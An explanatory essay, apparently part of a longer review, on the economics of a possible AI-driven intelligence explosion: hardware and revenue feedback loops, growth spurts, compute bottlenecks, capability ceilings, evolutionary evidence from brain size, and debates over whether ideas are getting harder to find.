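If progress in AI itself leads to better or more chips, hardware is no longer an outside input. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, two of which involve hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

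| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to update factories and print new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

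They estimate a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and a 90% chance from all three. They call these numbers, which don't account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, very rough.

Davidson and colleagues think the slowest feedback loops are the most likely to sustain acceleration. Historically, each doubling of hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs also included physical experiments, so Davidson and colleagues expect each doubling of AI thinking alone to produce fewer doublings, but still more than one.

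For chip production, the argument is mostly about copying. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so output doubles when inputs double. Any improvement in robot technology would raise the return further and make growth accelerate. The argument is weakest where it requires the same robots to do everything in the supply chain, including mining, because nobody has built an industry like that.

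Copying can hugely increase the number of machines even if they never get more intelligent. A robot workforce that could double itself and its factories every year would be about a thousand times as large after ten years. Trammell and Korinek review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, and find that automating production alone would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone. More chips could also raise AI capability directly, since a model usually gets better with more training compute even if its algorithms stay the same.

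### Revenue and the sum of the loops

AI doesn't have to design or build chips to bring more of them into the loop, because it can also earn the money to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic feedback to their model and find three loops whose strengths have to sum to more than 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration:

- In the software loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which improves the algorithms further.
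- In the training loop, more capable AI brings in money for training hardware and data, which make the next AI more capable even if the algorithms don't change.
- In the research hardware loop, the money pays for chips to run experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

The earlier condition used three elasticities: *a* from efficiency to capabilities, *b* from capabilities to the speed of improvement, and *d* for the direct path from efficiency to that speed. Three more are necessary here. A 1% rise in capabilities increases revenue by *y*%. A 1% rise in both training hardware and data increases capabilities by *h*%, and 1% more research hardware speeds up algorithmic improvement by *e*%. The condition is then

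*ab*/(1 − *d*) + *yh* + *aye*/(1 − *d*) > 1

where the terms are the strengths of the software, training and research hardware loops.

With the invented values *a* = 1, *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.5, *y* = 0.2, *h* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.5, the three loops have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Each is well below 1, but they add up to 1.1.

To see why the strengths add up, suppose capabilities grow by 1% a month. Revenue then grows by 0.2% a month, and so do hardware and data if the company keeps spending the same share of its revenue on them. Together, better AI and more research hardware can raise algorithmic efficiency by 0.8% a month. This adds 0.8% a month to capabilities, and the extra training hardware and data add 0.3%. So 1% growth in capabilities supports 1.1% growth, and the process accelerates.

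With hardware and data fixed, the same company would have a total elasticity of 0.8, and its progress would slow. Money can therefore take the place of higher returns to software research. The relevant returns then include how much customers will pay for better AI and how much hardware that money buys.

The result is sensitive to the price of chips. A single company can often buy more chips without raising the price much, but the whole industry can't. If higher prices reduced the growth of hardware and data by a third in the example, the strengths of the training and research hardware loops would fall to 0.2 and about 0.13. The total would then be about 0.93, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

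Cunningham and colleagues trace this line of research to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) worked out when automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In their model, growth accelerates if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. When they fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors in a simple simulation based on AI trends, a singularity follows within six years. But Ord's theorem implies that a real process with a minimum generation time would stop following that curve before the singularity, because each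 cycle of feedback would take at least that long.

Burtsev shows that improvements shared between laboratories can similarly add up, making the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is. For instance, two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so they are self-amplifying as a pair, but a regulator who checked each laboratory separately would find that neither is.

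### How much slower are the hardware loops?

The condition for the sum of the loops doesn't include delays, so a loop that takes years counts as much as one that takes weeks. In practice, the software loop would probably take effect first, because AI companies have access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research often depends on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and it requires physical experiments. Automating chip production also requires capable robots.

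Even after automation, the hardware loops would take longer. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that factories would need about 12 months to print as many AI chips as already exist. New factories take years to build. Money can arrive faster, because investors pay for much of AI companies' spending before the revenue comes in, but the companies still have to wait for the chips.

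The table below shows the gain each cycle would need for a loop to deliver tenfold growth every year on its own. The three-year figure for chip production is illustrative.

| Loop | Time per cycle | Gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Chip technology | 12 months | 10 times |
| Chip production | 3 years | 1,000 times |

These delays could shrink as technology improves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each fly has a tiny brain, so nature can already copy computing hardware far faster than industry does. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Flies also live on food that other organisms have made, whereas a chip factory depends on a long chain of mines, refineries and machine makers.

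The three authors consider several orders of events fairly plausible. The software and chip technology feedback loops might be too weak to sustain acceleration, leaving a gradual explosion that starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speeds up as robots expand chip production. Or software might quickly improve about a thousandfold and then slow down, with the hardware loops driving acceleration later. In their fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays so much that the other loops start before software progress has noticeably slowed.

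## When do high returns fail to produce an explosion?

A total elasticity above 1 makes progress accelerate only while it stays above 1, and several things can lower it before the acceleration has gone far. Returns can also be high in one part of AI research but low in another essential part. For example, faster coding doesn't help much if every new idea has to wait for an available chip to test it on.

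### Growth spurts

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each taking half the computation, and that AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process 100 times as efficient, its cost falls from 50 units to half a unit. The first still costs 50, so the total falls from 100 to 50.5, and training is only 1.98 times as efficient as before. Cunningham and colleagues express this as

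1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>

where *A* is the overall efficiency and *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub> are the efficiencies of the two processes. A 1% gain in *A*<sub>2</sub> raises *A* by the second process's share of the total cost. In the example, that is 0.5% at the start and about 0.01% after the hundredfold gain.

Progress of this kind can look like the start of an explosion. Suppose the second process begins with 90% of the cost and improves by 10% a month, and its own elasticity is 1.5, so its growth rate doubles with each fourfold gain.

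| Gain in the second process | Its monthly growth | Its share of the cost | Overall monthly growth | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1 |
| 4 times | 20% | 69% | 13.8% | 3.1 times |
| 16 times | 40% | 36% | 14.4% | 6.4 times |
| 64 times | 80% | 12% | 9.9% | 8.8 times |
| 256 times | 160% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.7 times |

The second process keeps accelerating, but overall growth peaks and then falls, and the overall gain never reaches tenfold. Someone who measured overall progress between the first two rows would find a total elasticity of about 1.4 and might forecast a singularity.

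Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their model it would end even sooner than in the table, because the AI that improves the second process gets better only when overall efficiency rises. Once the second process hardly affects overall efficiency, the feedback that drove the spurt fades.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. One example is a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, even a very clever AI can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have a lot of room to improve.

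Some researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and computing power, as when engineers make a trained model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take much more to test. But growth that stalls after a burst can pick up again if AI learns to improve the part of the process that was holding it back.

### Two conditions that can't compensate for each other

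Tadepalli applies the same idea to AI research as a whole. The standard growth model adds up research effort as if researchers differed only in how much they produce. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, as he does the assumption that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

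He therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much output a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do. If a model that can already code writes better code with the same computing power, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

The laboratory has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips for running AI. It divides both among the tasks to get the most research done. Humans can do all of the tasks, but AI can do only some. The tasks are complements, so extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

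Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, while above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The two-process formula corresponds to σ = 0.5, which the following table also uses for a laboratory with 100 human researchers.

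| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in human researchers | Total research output, in human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 9,251 |
| 90% | 10 million | 9,992 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 92,584 |

In the first three rows, efficiency rises while capability stays the same. Output approaches a limit of 10,000, because the last tenth of the tasks still depends on 100 people. The limit is 100 times their number because they can concentrate on that tenth, and plentiful work on the other tasks partly compensates for what they can't get done. In the fourth row, capability rises while efficiency stays the same. Output barely changes, because the same chips have more tasks to cover and there are no extra AI researchers. Only the last row, where both improve, shows a large gain.

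Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly each kind of progress responds to the technology level. Let η be the percentage rise in efficiency, and μ the percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks, when the technology level rises by 1%. With λ for duplication and β for idea difficulty, as before, the two conditions are

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first concerns the supply of AI researchers, which grows by a factor of 2<sup>η</sup> when technology doubles. If that were the only limit on research, the extra labour would speed up growth by a factor of 2<sup>λη</sup>, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would slow it by a factor of 2<sup>β</sup>. If λη is less than β, growth eventually slows, because research output cannot exceed the combined labour of humans and AI.

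The second condition concerns the tasks left to people. Shrinking the share of these tasks raises the limit they place on research, and raises it more when tasks can partly replace one another, which is why σ appears. With σ at 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples the limit. If the limit rises too slowly, growth slows even with unlimited AI labour. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that improve least come to make up most of the total cost.

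The two conditions are together sufficient in the model because there is no third limit. In the long run, research output grows as *A*<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ). The total elasticity therefore approaches 1 + λ*m* − β, which is above 1 exactly when both conditions hold. When they do, the model has a finite-time singularity, even though the AI never learns to do every task.

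*m* is the smaller of two numbers, not their sum, so a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. These examples use λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and σ = 0.5.

| η | μ | Long-run total elasticity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Acceleration |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.9 | Slowdown, because of the human-only tasks |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.9 | The same slowdown |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | Slowdown, because of too little AI labour |

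This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' rule, even though the rule adds up the feedback paths so that a strong one can offset a weak one. The rule describes one moment, and its elasticities can change. Suppose that, in the table's second row, AI can already do 95% of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as the human researchers. AI labour is still scarce at that point, and the total elasticity is about 2.2. Progress accelerates until the human-only tasks become the main constraint, and the elasticity then falls towards 0.9. A very high return can therefore be part of a growth spurt that ends without an explosion.

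The result depends on strong assumptions. Tadepalli keeps η and μ constant at every technology level, although the last few tasks might be much harder to automate than earlier ones. He also assumes that people always do some of the tasks. If AI did them all, the limit set by people would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, though on his estimates that condition is the more likely of the two to fail. AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which may be the scarcest input.

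### Do experiments limit the loop?

A million AI researchers can propose a million changes to a training method in an afternoon, but someone has to test which ones work. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to a software-driven explosion is that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point it may be impossible to go faster without more chips.

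In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how much the answer depends on σ, which here measures how well research labour can replace experimental computing power. They assume AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the number of chips is fixed.

| Substitution between labour and experiments | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
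| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

With σ above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that returns to research exceed 1. With σ below 1, the condition is far more demanding because fixed computing power limits total research effort. Growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas got *easier* to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. If it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

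The middle case can also prevent an explosion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research are 1.5. But if computing power has a weight of two thirds, only a third of λ counts, and the effective returns are 0.5. A similar adjustment in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) cuts their estimate of effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

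To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies respond to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should respond by using far more computing power per employee if the two replace each other easily, and should hardly change the mix if they don't. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from chip rental rates.

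The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is 2.58. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. Labour and computing power can therefore replace each other easily, so a software explosion looks possible.

Their second estimate instead counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models have grown so fast that the cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computation has become cheaper. On this measure, σ is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

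The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates of σ. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect either estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant. But if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

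The first estimate also depends on the sample period and on how computing prices are measured. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices in another way. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, even though 0.89 is below their model's threshold of 1. The difference from 1 is small enough that it could easily be noise.

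Forethought offers several reasons to think that AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips:

- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
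- Abundant labour improves each experiment. AI researchers could remove bugs beforehand, choose the most informative tests, and stop a run as soon as the important result was in.
- Research could move to methods that need less computation, such as better prompts and scaffolds. It might even replace training with explicit design, as in the early decades of AI.

The first reply works only if experiments of a fixed size remain useful. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm improves the leading model and the experiments in equal proportion. If training a laboratory's best model takes as much computing power as 30 experiments, it will still do so after the algorithms improve. Each gain in efficiency lets researchers run more tests if they only need a model as good as GPT-3, but not if they need to test their ideas near the frontier.

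A similar problem affects the reply about small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many tests, but it makes this gain only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

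But even a hard limit might be far off. The next table shows the most that unlimited labour could add to research effort if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The weight of computing power is the percentage by which research effort initially rises when computing power increases by 1%.

| σ | Computing power has a weight of one third | Computing power has a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
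| 0.5 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 81 times | 5.1 times |
| 0.9 | 19,683 times | 38 times |

If ideas keep getting harder to find, all eight cases rule out endless acceleration. But with σ at 0.9, research effort could still grow enough to cause a very large rise first. Knowing only that σ is below 1 is therefore much less informative than knowing its value and how scarce computing power already is.

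Forethought's best guess from past data is that the returns to research are between 1 and 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed. One reason is that each increase in the scale of computing has given researchers new easy discoveries to make, and these would stop coming if the scale stopped growing. The workarounds for limited hardware make a substantial speed-up on fixed chips plausible, but most of them would have to keep improving for the acceleration to sustain itself.

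### Better algorithms without broader ability

In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a loop can overcome all these obstacles and still accelerate only narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, and not the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Broad capabilities also accelerate only if the total elasticity exceeds 1 by enough to offset any weakening of the link between algorithms and those capabilities. For example, suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, but each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency weakens that link by 0.3%. After ten doublings of efficiency, efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing half as fast as at the start.

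High returns could be less likely to produce an explosion if broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. A program can test a faster training method thousands of times a day, but finding out whether a business strategy was wise takes longer. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI could plausibly surpass human researchers at improving algorithms while remaining worse than people at other practical work.

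Cunningham and colleagues admit that this division is too simple. A "narrow" acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and software development, where results are also easy to check, and would noticeably affect the economy. They imagine solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles and breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. Narrow progress could also suddenly become broad. A system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates itself while in use, which would help with almost everything.

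If major breakthroughs depend on research taste and narrow AI systems never acquire it, those systems may run out of improvements that are easy to test and then stall. The narrow acceleration would then be another growth spurt rather than an explosion.

### Ceilings

AI progress will eventually reach effective limits, as Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts. These limits could come from hardware, training data, the algorithmic approach, or intelligence itself.

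A fixed set of chips limits capability, even with the best possible software. The limit may come early if good algorithms need large training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of training computation adds nothing. With 100 units of computation, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect until the laboratory buys more chips.

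Gundlach and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for a milder version of this. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary, they account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it is independent of scale. This doesn't prove that progress on fixed chips would stop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because they expected more chips each year, and that they would look for different algorithms if the supply were fixed.

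Training data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to be a one-time boost, but AI might help produce much more of the material for later training, such as practice problems with checkable answers. They also cite the more optimistic view that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

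An algorithmic approach can also run out of improvements. Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. When an approach is nearly exhausted, a laboratory needs a different one to keep making progress, and high past returns to the old approach don't guarantee that the laboratory will find one.

We know least about the limit of intelligence itself. Forethought sees no good reason to expect it to be just above the human level. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science and engineering, rather than the most intelligent possible. Human abilities also vary widely, and people still gain from larger populations and greater specialisation. These are reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but they don't show how far above it an AI could get on a given set of chips.

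The height of a ceiling determines whether an explosion happens before it. Suppose that a system starts at a level of 1 and its speed of improvement is

0.1 × *A*<sup>2</sup> × (1 − *A*/*M*) per month

where *M* is the ceiling. Without the last factor, this is the power law with a total elasticity of 2, which has a singularity after ten months. With it, the elasticity falls as the system improves and drops below 1 halfway to the ceiling.

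| Ceiling, compared with the start | Monthly growth rate at the start | Highest monthly growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 9% | 25% |
| 100 times | 9.9% | 250% |

A ceiling at twice the starting level prevents any acceleration. With a ceiling at 100 times, growth becomes about 25 times as fast before it slows. Neither system ever reaches infinity, but only the first fails to explode in any useful sense of the word. (A minimum time for each research cycle would limit the peak in the last row.)

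A model with a singularity may fit real progress for only a short time, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that it can fit over a very large range of capabilities if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the start. Evidence that progress must stop somewhere therefore doesn't count against an explosion unless it also shows that progress would stop near the starting level.

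Whether high returns produce an explosion depends on how far AI is from the ceiling when it takes over the research. Forethought infers that an explosion is more likely if AI can automate research early, because human researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements by then.

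## What does the history of minds, science and software suggest about returns?

Nobody has watched an AI system do all of its own research for long enough to learn how quickly improvements run out, so people argue from older cases. Those who expect high returns usually start with the evolution of the human brain, while sceptics start with the rising cost of scientific and industrial research. The two records measure different things, so they need not contradict each other, and each supports somewhat less than its proponents claim.

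### Why human brains kept growing

Yudkowsky's evolutionary case for high returns starts from how the body divides its energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system or other organs. Natural selection should push this division towards a point where one more unit of energy would add about as much to fitness (success in leaving descendants) whichever organ received it.

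Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same thinking with only 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking is worth almost nothing, the brain should shrink, just as a household with enough light spends less on electricity when it buys better bulbs. If extra thinking is still worth having, the brain may grow, because each unit of energy now buys more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can raise total spending on lighting. Brains in the human line grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking kept adding to fitness, and that larger brains kept adding to thinking.

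Evolution got from an ape-like ancestor to people who do physics without a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against models in which every modest gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But this doesn't establish a law linking brain size to intelligence, because the design of the brain was changing too. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

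The record also combines two returns, the gain in thinking from a larger brain and the gain in fitness from better thinking. Only the first has an obvious counterpart in AI research. Data on living people don't help much to separate them, because brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3 and childhood nutrition could affect both.

Growth in brain size seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such. Difficult births might explain this, but he accepts that returns may have levelled off. So the fossils are evidence that returns held up on the way to human-level intelligence, but they provide little evidence about what happens beyond it.

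### Did selection have to work harder?

Brain size could still have grown steadily despite falling returns if selection for intelligence became much stronger. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took no longer than the earlier step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. But elapsed time is a poor measure of how strongly evolution selected for intelligence. Once our ancestors relied on intelligence to survive, more of the competition between them would have depended on it.

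Yudkowsky's reply uses a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population of size *N*, and if it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. If later mutations had brought only a hundredth of that advantage, the chance would have been 0.06% and each spread would have taken about 87,500 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. Evolution can spread many independent mutations at once, but a mutation that is useful only in combination with another has little advantage until the other is common. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the benefit of each improvement is unlikely to have collapsed.

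He admits a loophole. Small gains in intelligence might have brought outsized gains in fitness, as could happen if everyone tried to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. A machine working on a scientific problem gets no such outsized benefit from being slightly better than its rivals.

Human intelligence might also be a fluke. Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, and we see a case where it did because only those planets have observers. Yudkowsky addresses this possibility with an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, which he illustrates with lockpickers who have five hours to open five very hard locks. Nearly all of them fail, but the few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if one lock was ten times as hard as another. Similarly, if intelligence required several very improbable steps, the species that evolved it should find those steps spread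 across their planet's history. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to be a plausible interval between such steps, though an improbable step might lie further back, perhaps between spiders and lizards.

### From evolution to engineering

Natural selection works on a species from outside, a bit like a research team that never grows. Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion also requires the mind to improve itself. On his reading, brain size grew linearly over time or somewhat faster. Under his method for adding self-improvement, linear growth becomes exponential, and only faster-than-linear growth becomes faster than exponential. He also thinks stronger selection could explain all of the growth beyond linear. Taken at face value, the record fits steady exponential growth about as well as it fits a runaway. Brain volume also isn't a scale of intelligence, and a different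 scale would change the shape of the curve.

Engineers also face different difficulties than evolution does. They can design a freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because the half-finished versions are useless. Yudkowsky expects engineering to be easier than evolution at every stage, but he concedes that this doesn't determine the shape of the curve. Engineers might in principle need 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. He says this would astonish him, because human and chimpanzee brains share most of their architecture, and anyone who could build one should have little trouble building the other.

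That last argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that AI passes through something like an ancestral brain. Chess programs surpassed people by methods that don't carry over to other problems, as he notes, and language models learned to write software largely from text and code that people had already written. Evolution is therefore a weak guide to the order and spacing of AI's milestones.

### The price of a constant growth rate

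Most of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They count effective researchers by dividing spending on research by the wage of highly skilled workers. If a technology improves by the same percentage every year while the number of effective researchers doubles, each one's productivity has halved.

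Computer chips are their most famous case. Continuing to double chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated this from the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they counted only part of the budget, based on the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors.

The pattern recurs in many fields. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that research effort on new drugs rose ninefold from 1970, while approvals showed little trend. Productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its starting level by 2014. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund finds rising costs outside the United States as well.

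For the explosion debate, how far the technology advanced during this decline matters more than how fast the decline was. The appendix estimates the idea-difficulty parameter β for each field. The estimates below come from a check in which wages rise one percentage point a year faster than in the main calculation. The last column is calculated from β and gives the research effort needed to keep the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled.

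| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have a far lower β. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes chips about three million times as dense. An 18-fold rise in effort, spread over more than 21 doublings, is only about 14% per doubling. The same fact, that chips now need 18 times as many researchers, is therefore bad news for anyone who pays those researchers a salary and fairly good news for anyone who hopes that each doubling will supply twice as many of them. (Corn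 and cotton are the extremes among the crops, and both depend on what counts as research. With another measure, β is 3.8 for corn and 1.8 for cotton.)

Comparing fields is also risky because each is measured on its own scale. Suppose that chip density has to double ten times to double the economy's productivity. The same research would then have a β of 0.2 when measured by density and 2 when measured by productivity. So different values of β for chips and for the whole economy could describe the same discoveries. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a related doubt about whether constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". If we count transistors added instead of percentage growth, a chip researcher in 2014 added over 150,000 times as much density as one in 1971.

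### Are ideas the problem?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue that slow growth doesn't show that ideas are scarce, because that inference assumes a fixed link between ideas and growth. To examine ideas and growth separately, they matched patents to every private firm with employees in the United States since 1977.

Patents per dollar of research rose for firms as a whole, though they fell among the publicly traded firms that earlier researchers had mostly studied. A firm that doubled its research spending got about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more towards the end. Firms that patented more also grew more productive, and this link didn't weaken. But the growth that patents don't explain declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

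This weakens the case based on economy-wide evidence but doesn't overturn it, because their estimates aren't causal and they acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Their challenge applies less to the chip result, because density measures the technology directly and nobody has to guess how many ideas went into it.

Some of the decline may also come from how people organise research. The appendix cites work by Akcigit and Liu, who suggest that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. If so, some new drugs are expensive because firms don't share their failures, and a different kind of researcher might be able to change that.

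### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* builds a philosophical argument on the economic evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, leaving deeper and warier ones. He accepts that research productivity declines partly because people struggle to hold large bodies of knowledge in mind, and that AI would be better at this. But the easy ideas still run out, however capable the researcher. Even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

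Thorstad is right about the compounding, but the number of researchers can compound too. Suppose that AI software behaved like chip density, with a β of 0.2, and that each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers, none of whom duplicated another's work. After 20 doublings, keeping the original growth rate would take 16 times the original effort, and there would be about a million times as many researchers. With the economy's β of 2.5, it would take about 10<sup>15</sup> times the effort, and a million times as many researchers would be far too few. Thorstad's premise is true in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which one applies to AI.

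He also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computation produced roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the most advanced chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that the intelligence of computers grew as much.

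The straight lines in chess and Go partly reflect the logarithmic Elo scale, on which a steady rise means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad says that nobody has supplied a plausible measure with consistent exponential gains. Playing strength seems to be one, though he could fairly ask why the odds of winning at chess should count as intelligence. The 33-million-fold increase is less of a problem than it looks, because a laboratory that can run 33 million times as many AI researchers has a vastly larger workforce, whether or not that counts as greater intelligence.

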